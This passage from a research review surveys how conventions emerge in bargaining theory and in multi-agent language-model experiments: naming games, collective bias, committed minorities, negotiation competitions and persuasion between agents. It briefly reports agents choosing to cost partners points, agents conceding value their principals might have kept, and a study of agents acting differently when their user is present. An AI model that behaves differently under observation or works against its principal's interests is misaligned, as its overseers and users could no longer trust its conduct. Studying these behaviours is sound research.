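The tags in that model were equally common. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, the philosopher Justin Bruner showed that when one tag is rare, its carriers tend to do worse, even though nobody in his model is prejudiced and the two groups differ only in size. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, Cailin O'Connor (2017) tested whether this result holds in simulations closer to those of Axtell and colleagues.

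A stable convention can give one side more because the two sides learn at different speeds. In a group of 18 majority agents and two minority agents paired at random, a minority agent meets the majority in about 95% of its deals, while a majority agent meets the minority in about 11%. Minority agents therefore learn how to deal with the majority roughly nine times as fast as the majority learns how to deal with them. The minority agents settle on a demand early, and the majority then adapts to it.

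Learning fast is a disadvantage when the best early demand is low. Suppose the possible demands are 45, 50 and 55, and everyone starts by choosing at random. Asking for 45 always succeeds, while asking for 50 yields 33 on average and asking for 55 yields 18. Minority agents quickly learn to ask for 45, and majority agents eventually learn that they can get 55. In O'Connor's simulations of this game, a large enough majority was almost certain to end up with the larger share. Biologists call this pattern the Red King effect. O'Connor illustrates it with Thomas Schelling's game of chicken, in which a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver can still react and so has to swerve.

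If the possible demands are 20, 50 and 80, the effect reverses. Against random opponents, asking for 80 earns 27 on average and asking for 20 earns only 20, so fast learners lean towards asking for 80. The minority then has a slight advantage, although most runs of this game end in an equal split.

Several realistic additions bring the minority's disadvantage back, even in the game with demands of 20 and 80:

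- **Risk aversion.** Small certain gains become more attractive, so the minority learns to ask for less. O'Connor cites survey evidence from Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, which suggests that poorer minorities suffer more from the effect.
- **Wariness of strangers.** Agents with no experience of the other group open with the high demand. With demands of 30, 50 and 70 and a 90% majority, raising this tendency from its lowest to its highest level raised the majority's chance of ending up with 70 from 20% to about 85%.
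- **An existing custom.** If some agents arrive already expecting the majority to get more, the minority adapts to that before the majority has had time to learn anything else.

An experiment by Mohseni, O'Connor and Hannah Rubin suggests that people behave similarly. They divided 112 participants into groups for repeated bargaining over 14 trials, and members of the minority groups ended up with less. The difference was statistically significant, but with 14 trials its size is uncertain.

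These results do not carry over directly to a large retailer bargaining with small suppliers. The retailer's single system takes part in every deal, while each supplier bargains only occasionally, so the retailer has more chances to learn and, on this argument, should give way. A long memory protects it from this. An agent that remembers ten deals can change its strategy after ten new ones, but one that weighs 10,000 past deals equally will barely change after ten more. O'Connor explicitly connects her argument to Young's model, because short memories and frequent encounters both make an agent react quickly, which puts it at a disadvantage. A closer match for her minority would be the users of an uncommon and recognisable model, whose agents mostly bargain with agents running the dominant one.

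A worse fallback also makes an agent quicker to yield. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2020) points out that some of the earliest work on the demand game concerned power. Suppose an agent remembers ten opponents, some demanding 50 and the rest 70. If it gets nothing when talks fail, it will settle for 30 once five of them have demanded 70. If it can get 20 elsewhere, it will settle only after seven have. The agent with a fallback of 20 also starts demanding 70 sooner, after seven opponents have asked for 30, while the agent with no fallback needs eight. Early chance events therefore tend to favour the side with the better fallback, and once the other side has learned to ask for 30, the convention sustains itself.

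### How much depends on the learning rule

Some of these findings depend on the model's assumptions. Bruner's effect appears under four standard models of how behaviour spreads through a large population, but O'Connor notes that it disappears under a fifth, in which agents switch to the best reply at a rate that doesn't depend on how much they would gain. Her own simulations gave the minority a small advantage when agents could choose among nine demands, but this advantage disappeared when she made the agents risk-averse.

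Young's formula assumes that errors are rare and that a wild demand is no less likely than a slight one. *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* compares four cases, according to whether agents make an error less often when they would lose more by it, and whether they err only in their own favour. Each case leads to a different long-run split. Experiments in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* suggest that people's errors depend on the payoffs and tend to be in their own favour, which points towards a convention that gives both sides equal gains.

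Language models may err differently from the agents in Young's model. In that model, one side can overask less often than the other without changing the outcome, but the outcome can change greatly if one side never overasks. If training had made hirers' agents so accommodating that they never asked for a dollar too much, small errors could only push the price up.

Cleverer agents don't always get a larger share. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some agents think one step further and respond to the other side's likely reply. This helped in some cases, but when everyone was equally well informed about past deals, the long-run split was the same as if no one had this ability.

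Learning from very few past encounters can even prevent one side from dominating. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) studies a game much like the lane, in which each player either presses on or gives way. Earlier models predicted that one population would almost always end up pressing on and the other giving way. But when agents occasionally revise their behaviour after looking at only a few past encounters, both populations can settle into a mixture of the two. This equality is wasteful because agents that press on often run into each other.

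Theory supports equal splits most strongly when the two sides are alike in information, attitude to risk and fallback. Extreme conventions are easier to dislodge because the side that gets less has little to lose by proposing a change. In Young's example, a couple can make either partner the sole owner of their property, which is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other, or own it jointly, which is worth 3 to each. If they disagree, both get nothing. Under sole ownership, the partner without property has reason to propose a reversal once more than a sixth of potential partners would agree to it. Under joint ownership, a partner has reason to propose becoming the sole owner only once more than three-eighths would agree.

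Gallo found another way for the two sides to end up with equal shares. The only long-run convention is a 50–50 split if buyers and sellers get their news of past deals from the same network, everyone in it is equally well connected, and both sides have the same attitude to risk. In the van market, that would bring the price back to $80.

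## Do groups of language-model agents form conventions of their own?

The agents in the models described so far follow rules that their designers wrote. A language model already has habits from training, so a group of them might agree immediately for reasons unrelated to any shared history, or might never agree. Ashery and colleagues tested this by having language models play the naming game.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

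Each group contained 24 agents running the same model. The researchers' program repeatedly picked two at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed both players' choices and its own points from its last five meetings. The program shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, so the agents could not agree just by picking the first letter. The prompt gave the impression that the agent was playing 100 rounds against a single partner, and it did not mention a group or offer a reward for group-wide agreement.

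The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced. Groups of each model settled on a single letter, following much the same course as the theoretical naming game. Three of the models reached agreement by round 15, where a round is a batch of meetings that grows with the size of the group, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters on the list.

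That 26-letter version shows how easily a habit from training can be mistaken for a convention. The groups settled on A, but agents with empty memories already chose A overwhelmingly, so agents that had never met would have agreed nearly as well. The ten-letter list did not include A.

### How unbiased agents make a biased group

The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. With every model, an agent with no memory picked each letter about half the time. Yet groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 groups in 36 of 40, and Claude groups in 26 of 40. Forty flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about one time in 12, so the Claude result could be luck, but the other results are too uneven for that. This pattern is called collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options even when its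 members show no preference alone.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias through the first three meetings of a Llama 3.1 agent. In the first, the agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. In the second, it repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's letter after a miss, each at least 95% of the time for both letters. Because the possible histories were equally common, it still chose the two letters about equally often, with M at 48.7%. In the third, it began to treat the letters differently. The table shows how often it chose the letter its last partner had used.

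| First two meetings | Last partner used M | Last partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, then missed again | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched, then missed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Missed, then matched | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The agent follows its partner to M more readily than to Q in every row, and the gap is widest after two misses. Over all eight histories, M now has 56.3%. Agents therefore start to meet M more often and match on it more often, so its lead grows. A developer who tested this model with an empty memory would miss the model's bias, which appears only when there is a history. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it showed a similar bias by the second meeting when choosing between two random strings.

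Interaction can also strengthen or reverse an existing preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history of five meetings. This let them simulate very large groups without running the models. Single agents of all four models began with nearly identical leanings between "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents leaned towards "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents towards "his". Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

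Large groups were more predictable than small ones. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share of runs in which they chose "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why size matters. Treat each agent's leaning as a set of probabilities over *K* names. A speaker says one name, drawn at random according to its own leaning, and the listener shifts a fraction α of the way towards that name. Let *U* be the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities, which is 1/*K* when the group is undecided and 1 when everyone agrees. In a completely undecided group of *N* agents, each meeting raises *U* on average by

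(α²/*N*²) × (1 − 1/*K*).

Even when nobody favours any name, each meeting gives the group a random push towards one, because the speaker has to say something and the listener treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. If speakers could pass on their exact leanings, an undecided group would stay undecided. Going from 8 agents to 800 makes the random push 10,000 times weaker per meeting but makes the push from a slight shared preference only 100 times weaker, so in a large enough group the preference determines the outcome. Tanaka found this pattern with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". Some groups of eight settled on "Dog" and others on "Cat", while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

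In a big market where most agents run one model, anyone who can query that model might predict the winning convention, which nobody could have done in the classical naming game.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a name

Ashery and colleagues next started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. As in the experiments with people, the group switched once there were enough committed agents, but the number needed varied widely.

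| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against M | Committed agents needed against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

Only Claude came close to the 25% threshold that Centola and colleagues found with people. The favoured letter, M, was usually harder to dislodge. In Llama 3.1 groups, agents drifted from Q to M without any opposition. The 2% figure, which people sometimes quote as a sign of how fragile these groups are, is one agent among 48. It comes from three runs in which agents remembered their last three meetings, while the other models' agents remembered five. The thresholds also depend on the time allowed, since for most models the researchers counted only switches within 30 rounds.

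The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention varies similarly widely across other models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reran the game with twelve small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nine formed a convention and were then tested with a committed minority. A minority of 20% overturned the convention in two models, 30% in another two and 40% in three. In the remaining two, even a 40% minority did not overturn it.

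In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other, whereas agents in a real market deal with some partners far more than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the four models' recorded choices to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. In a network where a few agents had very many contacts, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. For most models, a smaller share of committed agents could change the convention in a network than in a freely mixing group, so the thresholds in the table may overstate how robust conventions are. A large retailer's agent, which deals with thousands of suppliers that rarely deal with each other, would be one of the agents with very many contacts.

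### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections to the original experiment. They argue that after a match, the program cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched, so the code itself makes further matches on that name likely. Their main objection, data leakage, is that the models were trained on the literature on coordination games and may simply be reproducing its findings.

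They tested this by showing the game's description to 14 models, ten times each. Most of the models identified the game as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that everyone would converge, though the models were less reliable on this question.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the paring rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only on pairs. Different pairs match on different names, they argue, so something else still has to bring the whole group together. Later experiments make the objection about the paring rule matter less. The groups in *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also converge, even though a listener only adds the name it heard to a list of the last 20 and the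 prompt mentions neither rewards nor a goal of agreement.

In their reply, the researchers argue that leakage does not explain the results. When asked whether they were facing one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. If agents believed this and stuck rigidly to their first successful name, the group would split into pairs with different names. A memorised script also would not explain why a committed minority can change a settled group's convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon the name Q without any pressure.

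The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agents' rule of repeating after a match and switching after a miss may well come from training, and the reply accepts that the rule would be a reasonable inference from the prompt. Textbooks don't specify which letter a group will settle on, so training doesn't explain that outcome as readily. Prior learning also affects how people play, though to a lesser degree. Barrie and Törnberg cite research showing that economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

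Bin Tareaf's rerun shows how badly an experiment can mislead when it does not distinguish between conventions that agents learn from each other and preferences they already share. Six of the twelve models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. Five of those six had full records, and in all five the agents matched in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. They could not have learned this from each other. When each agent saw the ten names in its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 meetings, so the agents were now adjusting to each other to some extent. All five models still settled on the same name, which suggests that a shared preference for it explained much of the agreement. By comparison, the theoretical naming game takes about 2,000 meetings.

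Better evidence for learning comes from Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026). Before their experiment, they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,000 times to choose among ten letters with no memory, and its choices were close to uniform. Agents running that model still narrowed their choices from many letters to a few within a couple of hundred meetings. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents had to invent words for five unfamiliar images. At first they used many words and mostly failed to understand each other, but after 200 rounds they shared one word for each image. Training could have taught them how such games usually go, but it is unlikely to have taught them which invented words to use.

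### What memory and contacts change

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 simulations with 16 agents, each connected to three neighbours. Some networks had short paths between any two agents, and others consisted of tight clusters with few links between them. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths: pairs matching at the end | 99.6% | 85.2% |
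| Short paths: meetings until the group settled | 419 | 615 |
| Clusters: pairs matching at the end | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Clusters: meetings until the group settled | 926 | 190 |

A longer memory hurt coordination in both kinds of network because agents held on to letters that the rest of the group had dropped. In clustered networks, it also made groups settle much sooner, but each cluster settled on its own letter. Agents that linked two clusters matched less often than others in every network because the two clusters used different letters. A firm that trades on two platforms with different customs might have the same problem, and giving its agent more history would probably make the problem worse.

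Agents usually take longer to agree when each can meet only a few others. In the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, QwQ-32B agents with four neighbours each took between 1.3 and 12 times as long as agents that could meet anyone. The network rarely affected which word won, and in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word prevailed under all conditions. But GPT-4o groups that mixed freely nearly always chose "she" over "he", while groups of 100,000 agents with four neighbours each chose "he" every time. Testing a freely mixing group could therefore lead to the wrong prediction about a sparsely connected one.

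The form of the memory matters as well as its length. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) used a signalling game devised by David Lewis. One agent sees four coloured shapes, learns which is the target and sends a short code. The other agent uses the code to guess the target. The codes have no meaning at first. Both agents ran on gpt-5.4-mini, played 200 rounds and always saw their last 20 exchanges. Some agents also had an extra store of information.

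When there were 27 possible codes and the receiver had only the recent exchanges to go on, it was right in 66% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 25% for guessing. With a private notebook that the agent rewrote every round, accuracy was 65%. With a private codebook of ten slots, it fell to 53% because outdated entries piled up and contradicted newer ones. Accuracy was highest, at 83%, with a public board on which the system listed the codes that had worked so far. Each figure is an average over only three runs, so small differences mean little. The notebook did better in another part of the study, reaching 87% with 25 codes.

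Talebirad and colleagues discount the public board because agents that read codes from a table do not have to form a convention themselves. That standard seems too strict for a market. Other codes would have worked equally well, and each agent used the ones on the board because the other did. In adaptive play, too, a convention can exist entirely in a shared record.

### Groups that mix models

In all the groups described so far, every agent ran the same model. Negotiating agents will often run different models, so Minegishi and colleagues tested which model's habits would prevail in a mixed group. They took three models of different strength from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and put eight agents of each into a group. The agents began with memories filled with a meaningless five-letter name, which was different for each model.

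In all seven model families the researchers tried, the strongest model's name won most often. With Google's Gemma 4, it won 78% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In groups of two models, the stronger model's name won between 67% and 83% of runs. When the researchers combined three models of similar size from different families, the models' names won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split.

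No name is better than another, so the usual kind of intelligence doesn't help here. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to consistency. A stronger model's agents more reliably say whichever name is most common in their memory, so a few contrary examples change their behaviour less. Weaker agents switch names more easily, so the group gradually moves towards the name the more consistent agents use. This resembles the Red King effect, in which the side that adapts slowly makes the other side adapt to it.

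They fitted a strength *w* to each model. If *x*ₖ is how large a share of the conversation name *k* has, and *w*ₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it, the share changes at the rate

*x*ₖ × (*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²),

where the sum runs over all the names. A name gains ground when its strength times its share is above the group's average. For Gemma 4 the fitted strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. In a contest between only the largest and the smallest model, the equation implies that the largest model's name would tend to win from any share above 42%, while the smallest model's name would need more than 58%. A clear majority of weaker agents could therefore still impose its custom on stronger ones. The equation is only a rough guide, as its predictions for each round correlated with the actual changes at 0.65.

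Mixed groups that talk more freely also appear to have leaders. In *KoAGE* (2026), four different models coined names together and agreed on one in 31 of 32 sessions. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash, proposed 25 of those 31 names. The first speaker proposed the winning name in only eight sessions, so speaking first does not by itself explain their success.

Nobody gains or loses by using one name instead of another, so agents with this kind of influence didn't benefit from it. If the agents were choosing between a 70–30 and a 30–70 split, the same influence would be very valuable.

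### Giving, sharing and punishing

In games where interests conflict, researchers have mostly studied whether agents cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a donor game, in which agents met in random pairs and decided how much of their resources to give away. After several rounds, the half with the most resources survived into the next generation. New agents received advice from the survivors and wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes compared this turnover to AI companies releasing one model after another.

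*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. These models are now long out of date, but the finding that identical rules led different models to opposite outcomes is still useful. It is less clear whether the agents became more generous because generosity succeeded. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites a little kinder, its agents will grow more generous over ten generations even if kindness gives them no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not exclude this explanation. Excluding it would require a comparison group in which survival did not depend on wealth, which the later market study included.

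GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, poses a similar problem in which agents share a resource and can exhaust it by taking too much. In both games, an agent that holds back gives up something it could have kept, so a lasting pattern of restraint would be closer to a norm than a convention.

Bin Tareaf's 2026 experiments included a game of this kind. Four agents each received 20 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every agent 0.4 points, so contributing a point earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. People typically contribute about half at first, then less and less as they see others holding back. Eight of eleven models also began near half, but after ten rounds seven of the eleven were contributing more than at the start, three the same amount and one less.

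In one version, agents could punish another agent by spending one point to take three away. Punishment sustains many human norms, and people contribute more when they have this option. But among the nine models for which a comparison was possible, final contributions fell in four, in the worst case by 53% of what the agents had to spend. Contributions fell furthest in the models whose agents punished most.

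Most new models reason before they act, so it matters whether reasoning makes agents more selfish. Tests on twelve small models gave mixed evidence. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to think step by step cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate by 99 percentage points, but listing the two actions in the opposite order also cut the rate of the larger Qwen3-14B by 58 points. The only model with special training in reasoning cooperated in 73% of rounds, less than most of the others. The effect of size is also unclear. Among the Qwen3 models, the largest contributed nothing to the common pool by the last round and the smallest contributed everything, but in the older Qwen2.5 family the larger of two models gave more. All twelve models could run on one consumer graphics card, so the question remains open for the models that firms would actually use.

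### Repetition or habit?

An experimenter can tell a convention from a trained-in habit by checking whether the opposite pattern would also have lasted. Ashery and colleagues tested this by starting groups with memories that contained only Q or only M. With Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the group kept whichever letter it started with, so those letters were full conventions, maintained by what each agent had seen others do. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M straight away. Their agreement on M looked the same as the other groups' agreement, but no alternative was stable, so it is better described as a habit that appears only after a few meetings.

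Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two explanations of their agents' choices to see whether the agents acted on what they expected of others. The first is that an agent picks the letter its recent partners used most, and the second is that it picks the letter that has earned it the most on average. The first fitted better at every memory length, which puts these agents closer to adaptive play than to Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots. Claude Haiku 4.5, given 240 of the same histories, made the same choice as Gemini 95% of the time.

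Where interests conflict, Bin Tareaf's results look much more like habit. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, he changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better move. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in the ordinary game, where it earns more points, but here it only lost points. In a bargaining test, he offered agents between 10 and 50 points out of 100 and guaranteed them 40 if they refused. Only the reasoning-trained model consistently turned down offers below 40, as an agent that understood its fallback would. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10.

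The experiments show that language-model agents can form real conventions through repetition when they all want to match and have no preference about how. None of the experiments put agents in the position of the two firms in the lane, each wanting the other to wait, or gave an agent a principal whose interests it had to protect. Agents may have trouble in those situations. Ashery and colleagues' prompt described a partnership in which both players always won or lost together, yet agents sometimes chose to lose points to lower their partner's score.

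## Which bargaining habits pay when both sides use AI agents?

When two firms' agents first meet, they have no shared history, so each bargains as its training and prompt lead it to. Whatever happens becomes the first precedent between them. Firms compare results and keep the agents that do well, so a profitable habit can spread through a market even if no agent learns from another.

### Warm prompts and dominant prompts

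The largest test of which bargaining habits work best is the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT in early 2025. Its 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that newer models have since surpassed. To keep the model's own habits from affecting the results, the organisers began every prompt with an instruction to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation".

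Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and then submitted an agent to bargain over a used table. After seeing how their agents compared with the others, they could revise their prompts for the final round, in which each of 197 agents met every other agent in both roles. The agents in the final negotiated the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the chair sale, one side could gain a dollar only if the other lost it. The contracts covered several issues, some of which mattered more to one side than to the other, so agents could raise their combined total by trading concessions. When a negotiation failed, agents earned nothing in the price games and 500 points in the contract games, out of a maximum of 3,500. They reached a deal in 75% of negotiations over the table, 69% over the employment contract, 68% over the chair and 63% over the rental contract.

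The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (being firm and pressing one's own needs). A prompt could score high on both. The figures below use the study's estimates to compare two prompts that score 50 points apart on one trait and the same on the other.

| Game (average score) | 50 points warmer, all negotiations | 50 points warmer, completed deals only | 50 points more dominant, all negotiations | 50 points more dominant, completed deals only |
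|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table ($37) | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Used chair ($28) | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment (1,634 points) | +112 | −33 | no clear effect | +28 |
| Rental (1,900 points) | +226 | −90 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warm agents earned more in every game because they reached more deals, though they usually earned slightly less per deal than colder agents. In the rental game, 50 extra points of warmth raised the two sides' combined score by about 520 points on average, but among completed deals warmth had no clear effect on the combined score. A completed rental deal was worth roughly 4,500 points more to the pair than a failed negotiation, so the gain is equivalent to about 12 more deals per 100 negotiations. Warm agents asked more questions and thanked their counterparts more often, and negotiations with more of both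 were more likely to end in agreement, but the contracts were no better.

Dominance helped agents claim value, but only in some games. It added $4 when agents bought or sold a chair, a worthwhile improvement on the average gain of about $41. In the employment game, it added 28 points, little more than 1% of what a deal was worth. Dominance also reduced the total value of completed contracts by well under half a percent.

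Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. The evidence is indirect. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations failed more often, but an agent's dominance score had no detectable effect on its deal rate in any of the four games.

All these effects are small compared with the variation between negotiations. Warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less of the differences in what agents earned. Even the prompt as a whole explained only about 3% in the rental game, judging by the spread of the agents' averages. Entrants also chose their own style, so the people who wrote warm prompts may have given their agents better advice in other ways. The agent that earned the most in the contract games planned at length before it made an offer, weighing its priorities, its limits and what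 the other side probably wanted. Only one other agent left its counterparts more satisfied. Manipulative tactics helped another agent claim a large share, but its counterparts rated the experience very poorly.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it. If so, a retailer whose suppliers depend on it has the least to gain from a warm agent.

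Crystal Qian, Kehang Zhu and colleagues found a similar tension between closing deals and claiming value in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (2026), which put people, language models and Bayesian agents into one trading game. A Bayesian agent keeps a running estimate of what the others want and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. These agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their offers. People and language models earned about the same but bargained differently. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made concessions in cautious offers that other players seldom refused, while people took more risks and cared more about fairness.

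### When an agent gives ground so that everyone gets something

Every agent in the MIT competition ran the same model, so only the instructions could make a difference. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to its *Project Deal*, varied both the model and the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

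Each participant also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agents understood their tastes. On average, an agent put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as its person did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be. But although the agents traded well, the market still fell short, mostly because they knew too little about the people they were trading for.

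The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did, and ruthless instructions gave only a small advantage. Agents told to cooperate made concessions so that everyone left with a book.

Whether such an agent lets its principal down depends on what the principal wanted. Suppose Ana's agent could get her second choice only through a swap that leaves Ben with nothing, so it settles for her fourth choice and Ben gets a book. Ana does worse by her own ranking, and nobody asked her. But she had joined an event meant to find a book for everyone, and she might have done the same if she had been trading in person. Her agent also has only a rough idea of her tastes, so there is a fair chance that she would have preferred the book it took to the one it gave up.

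Ana might also favour cooperative agents out of self-interest. Before trading starts, nobody knows whose agent will end up without a book, so a market in which every agent gives ground works like insurance. But if only Ana's agent gives ground, she helps insure the others and gets no cover herself. Cooperation of this kind would therefore be a norm rather than a convention.

The excuse is weaker when the principal is a business. If the owner's agent rents out the van for $65 when it could have got $80, it has cost the owner $15, and the hirer's satisfaction doesn't justify that unless the owner's instructions allow for it.

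### The side that can refuse

Some models are much easier to persuade to give up money than others. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a game between a requester and a holder. The requester has up to ten turns to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception. The holder is told that it has won $100 in a lottery, and that it may donate or invest if that seems reasonable but should keep as much as possible. Fifteen agents, from leading commercial models to small open ones, played both roles against one another in 1,049 games.

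Every requester faced every holder, so the researchers could separate the requester's persuasiveness from the holder's willingness to give. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, compared with 2% for the requester's. Changing the holder could move the average transfer by as much as $84, while changing the requester could move it by at most $25.

A few extreme agents account for part of this gap. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and two agents that the researchers had trained on persuasive dialogues gave away a great deal. Without those five, the holder explained 22% of the variation and the requester 4%.

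Changing whom they pleaded for didn't help the requesters either. In half the games they pleaded for one particular person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. Their messages differed a good deal, but they raised about the same share of the money, 20% for the person and 22% for the group.

Holders gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and more than half but not all of the money in only 3%. Their early moves largely predicted the outcome. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. The holders that most often refused the opening request also tended to lose the least overall, but giving little on the first turn could also be safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused just 27% of opening requests, but it gave only about $4.50 on average on the first turn and lost 11% of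 its money overall.

All the holders had the same instructions and no earlier exchange with the requester, yet their first-turn refusal rates ranged from 27% to 100%. Refusal is therefore a habit learned in training, and Sadab and colleagues showed that further training can make it more or less frequent.

To remove the habit, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant is always the one persuading and hardly ever has to decline anything. This raised the share of its money that the model gave away as a holder from 12% to 84%. To install the habit, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the replies of two holders that never lost. This cut the share it gave away from 95% to 1%. They also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to be a better requester, then played the trained and untrained versions against each other. The table shows how much of $100 the requester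 got on average.

| | Untrained holder | Trained holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained requester** | $90.60 | $0.00 |
| **Trained requester** | $99.00 | $2.10 |

The untrained holder was so generous that a better requester had little left to win, so we can't tell from the table which kind of training is more powerful in general. The table does show that a requester's skill can make almost no difference against a good holder.

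The first of these experiments should worry any firm that builds a sales agent and then lets it buy things. Training on sales talk could make the agent easier to persuade to give money away. The firm might not notice, because the usual safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation isn't harmful. The agents that raised the most money weren't reliably the ones that kept the most, so the firm can't judge one skill from the other. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the better agents at asking for money but gave away 30% when it was the one holding the money.

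Refusing works so well here because there is no surplus to share. The holder gets nothing in return for its money, so any deal leaves it worse off. In the van-hire market, an owner's agent that turned down every offer would lose its share of the $40 surplus each time. Sadab and colleagues did not test their trained holder in a game with something to trade, so it may have learned either to protect its principal's money or simply to say no. They also suspect that holders differ partly because some models follow the instruction to keep the money more closely than others.

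### How agents behave with their user present

In these tournaments nobody advised the agents once the bargaining began, but many real users will want to check in and approve the result. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a written description of what their user wanted with agents that could ask their user questions in a private chat and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. The study covered 11,200 runs across seven bargaining games and eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Both sides always ran the same model, and a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Terra played the user.

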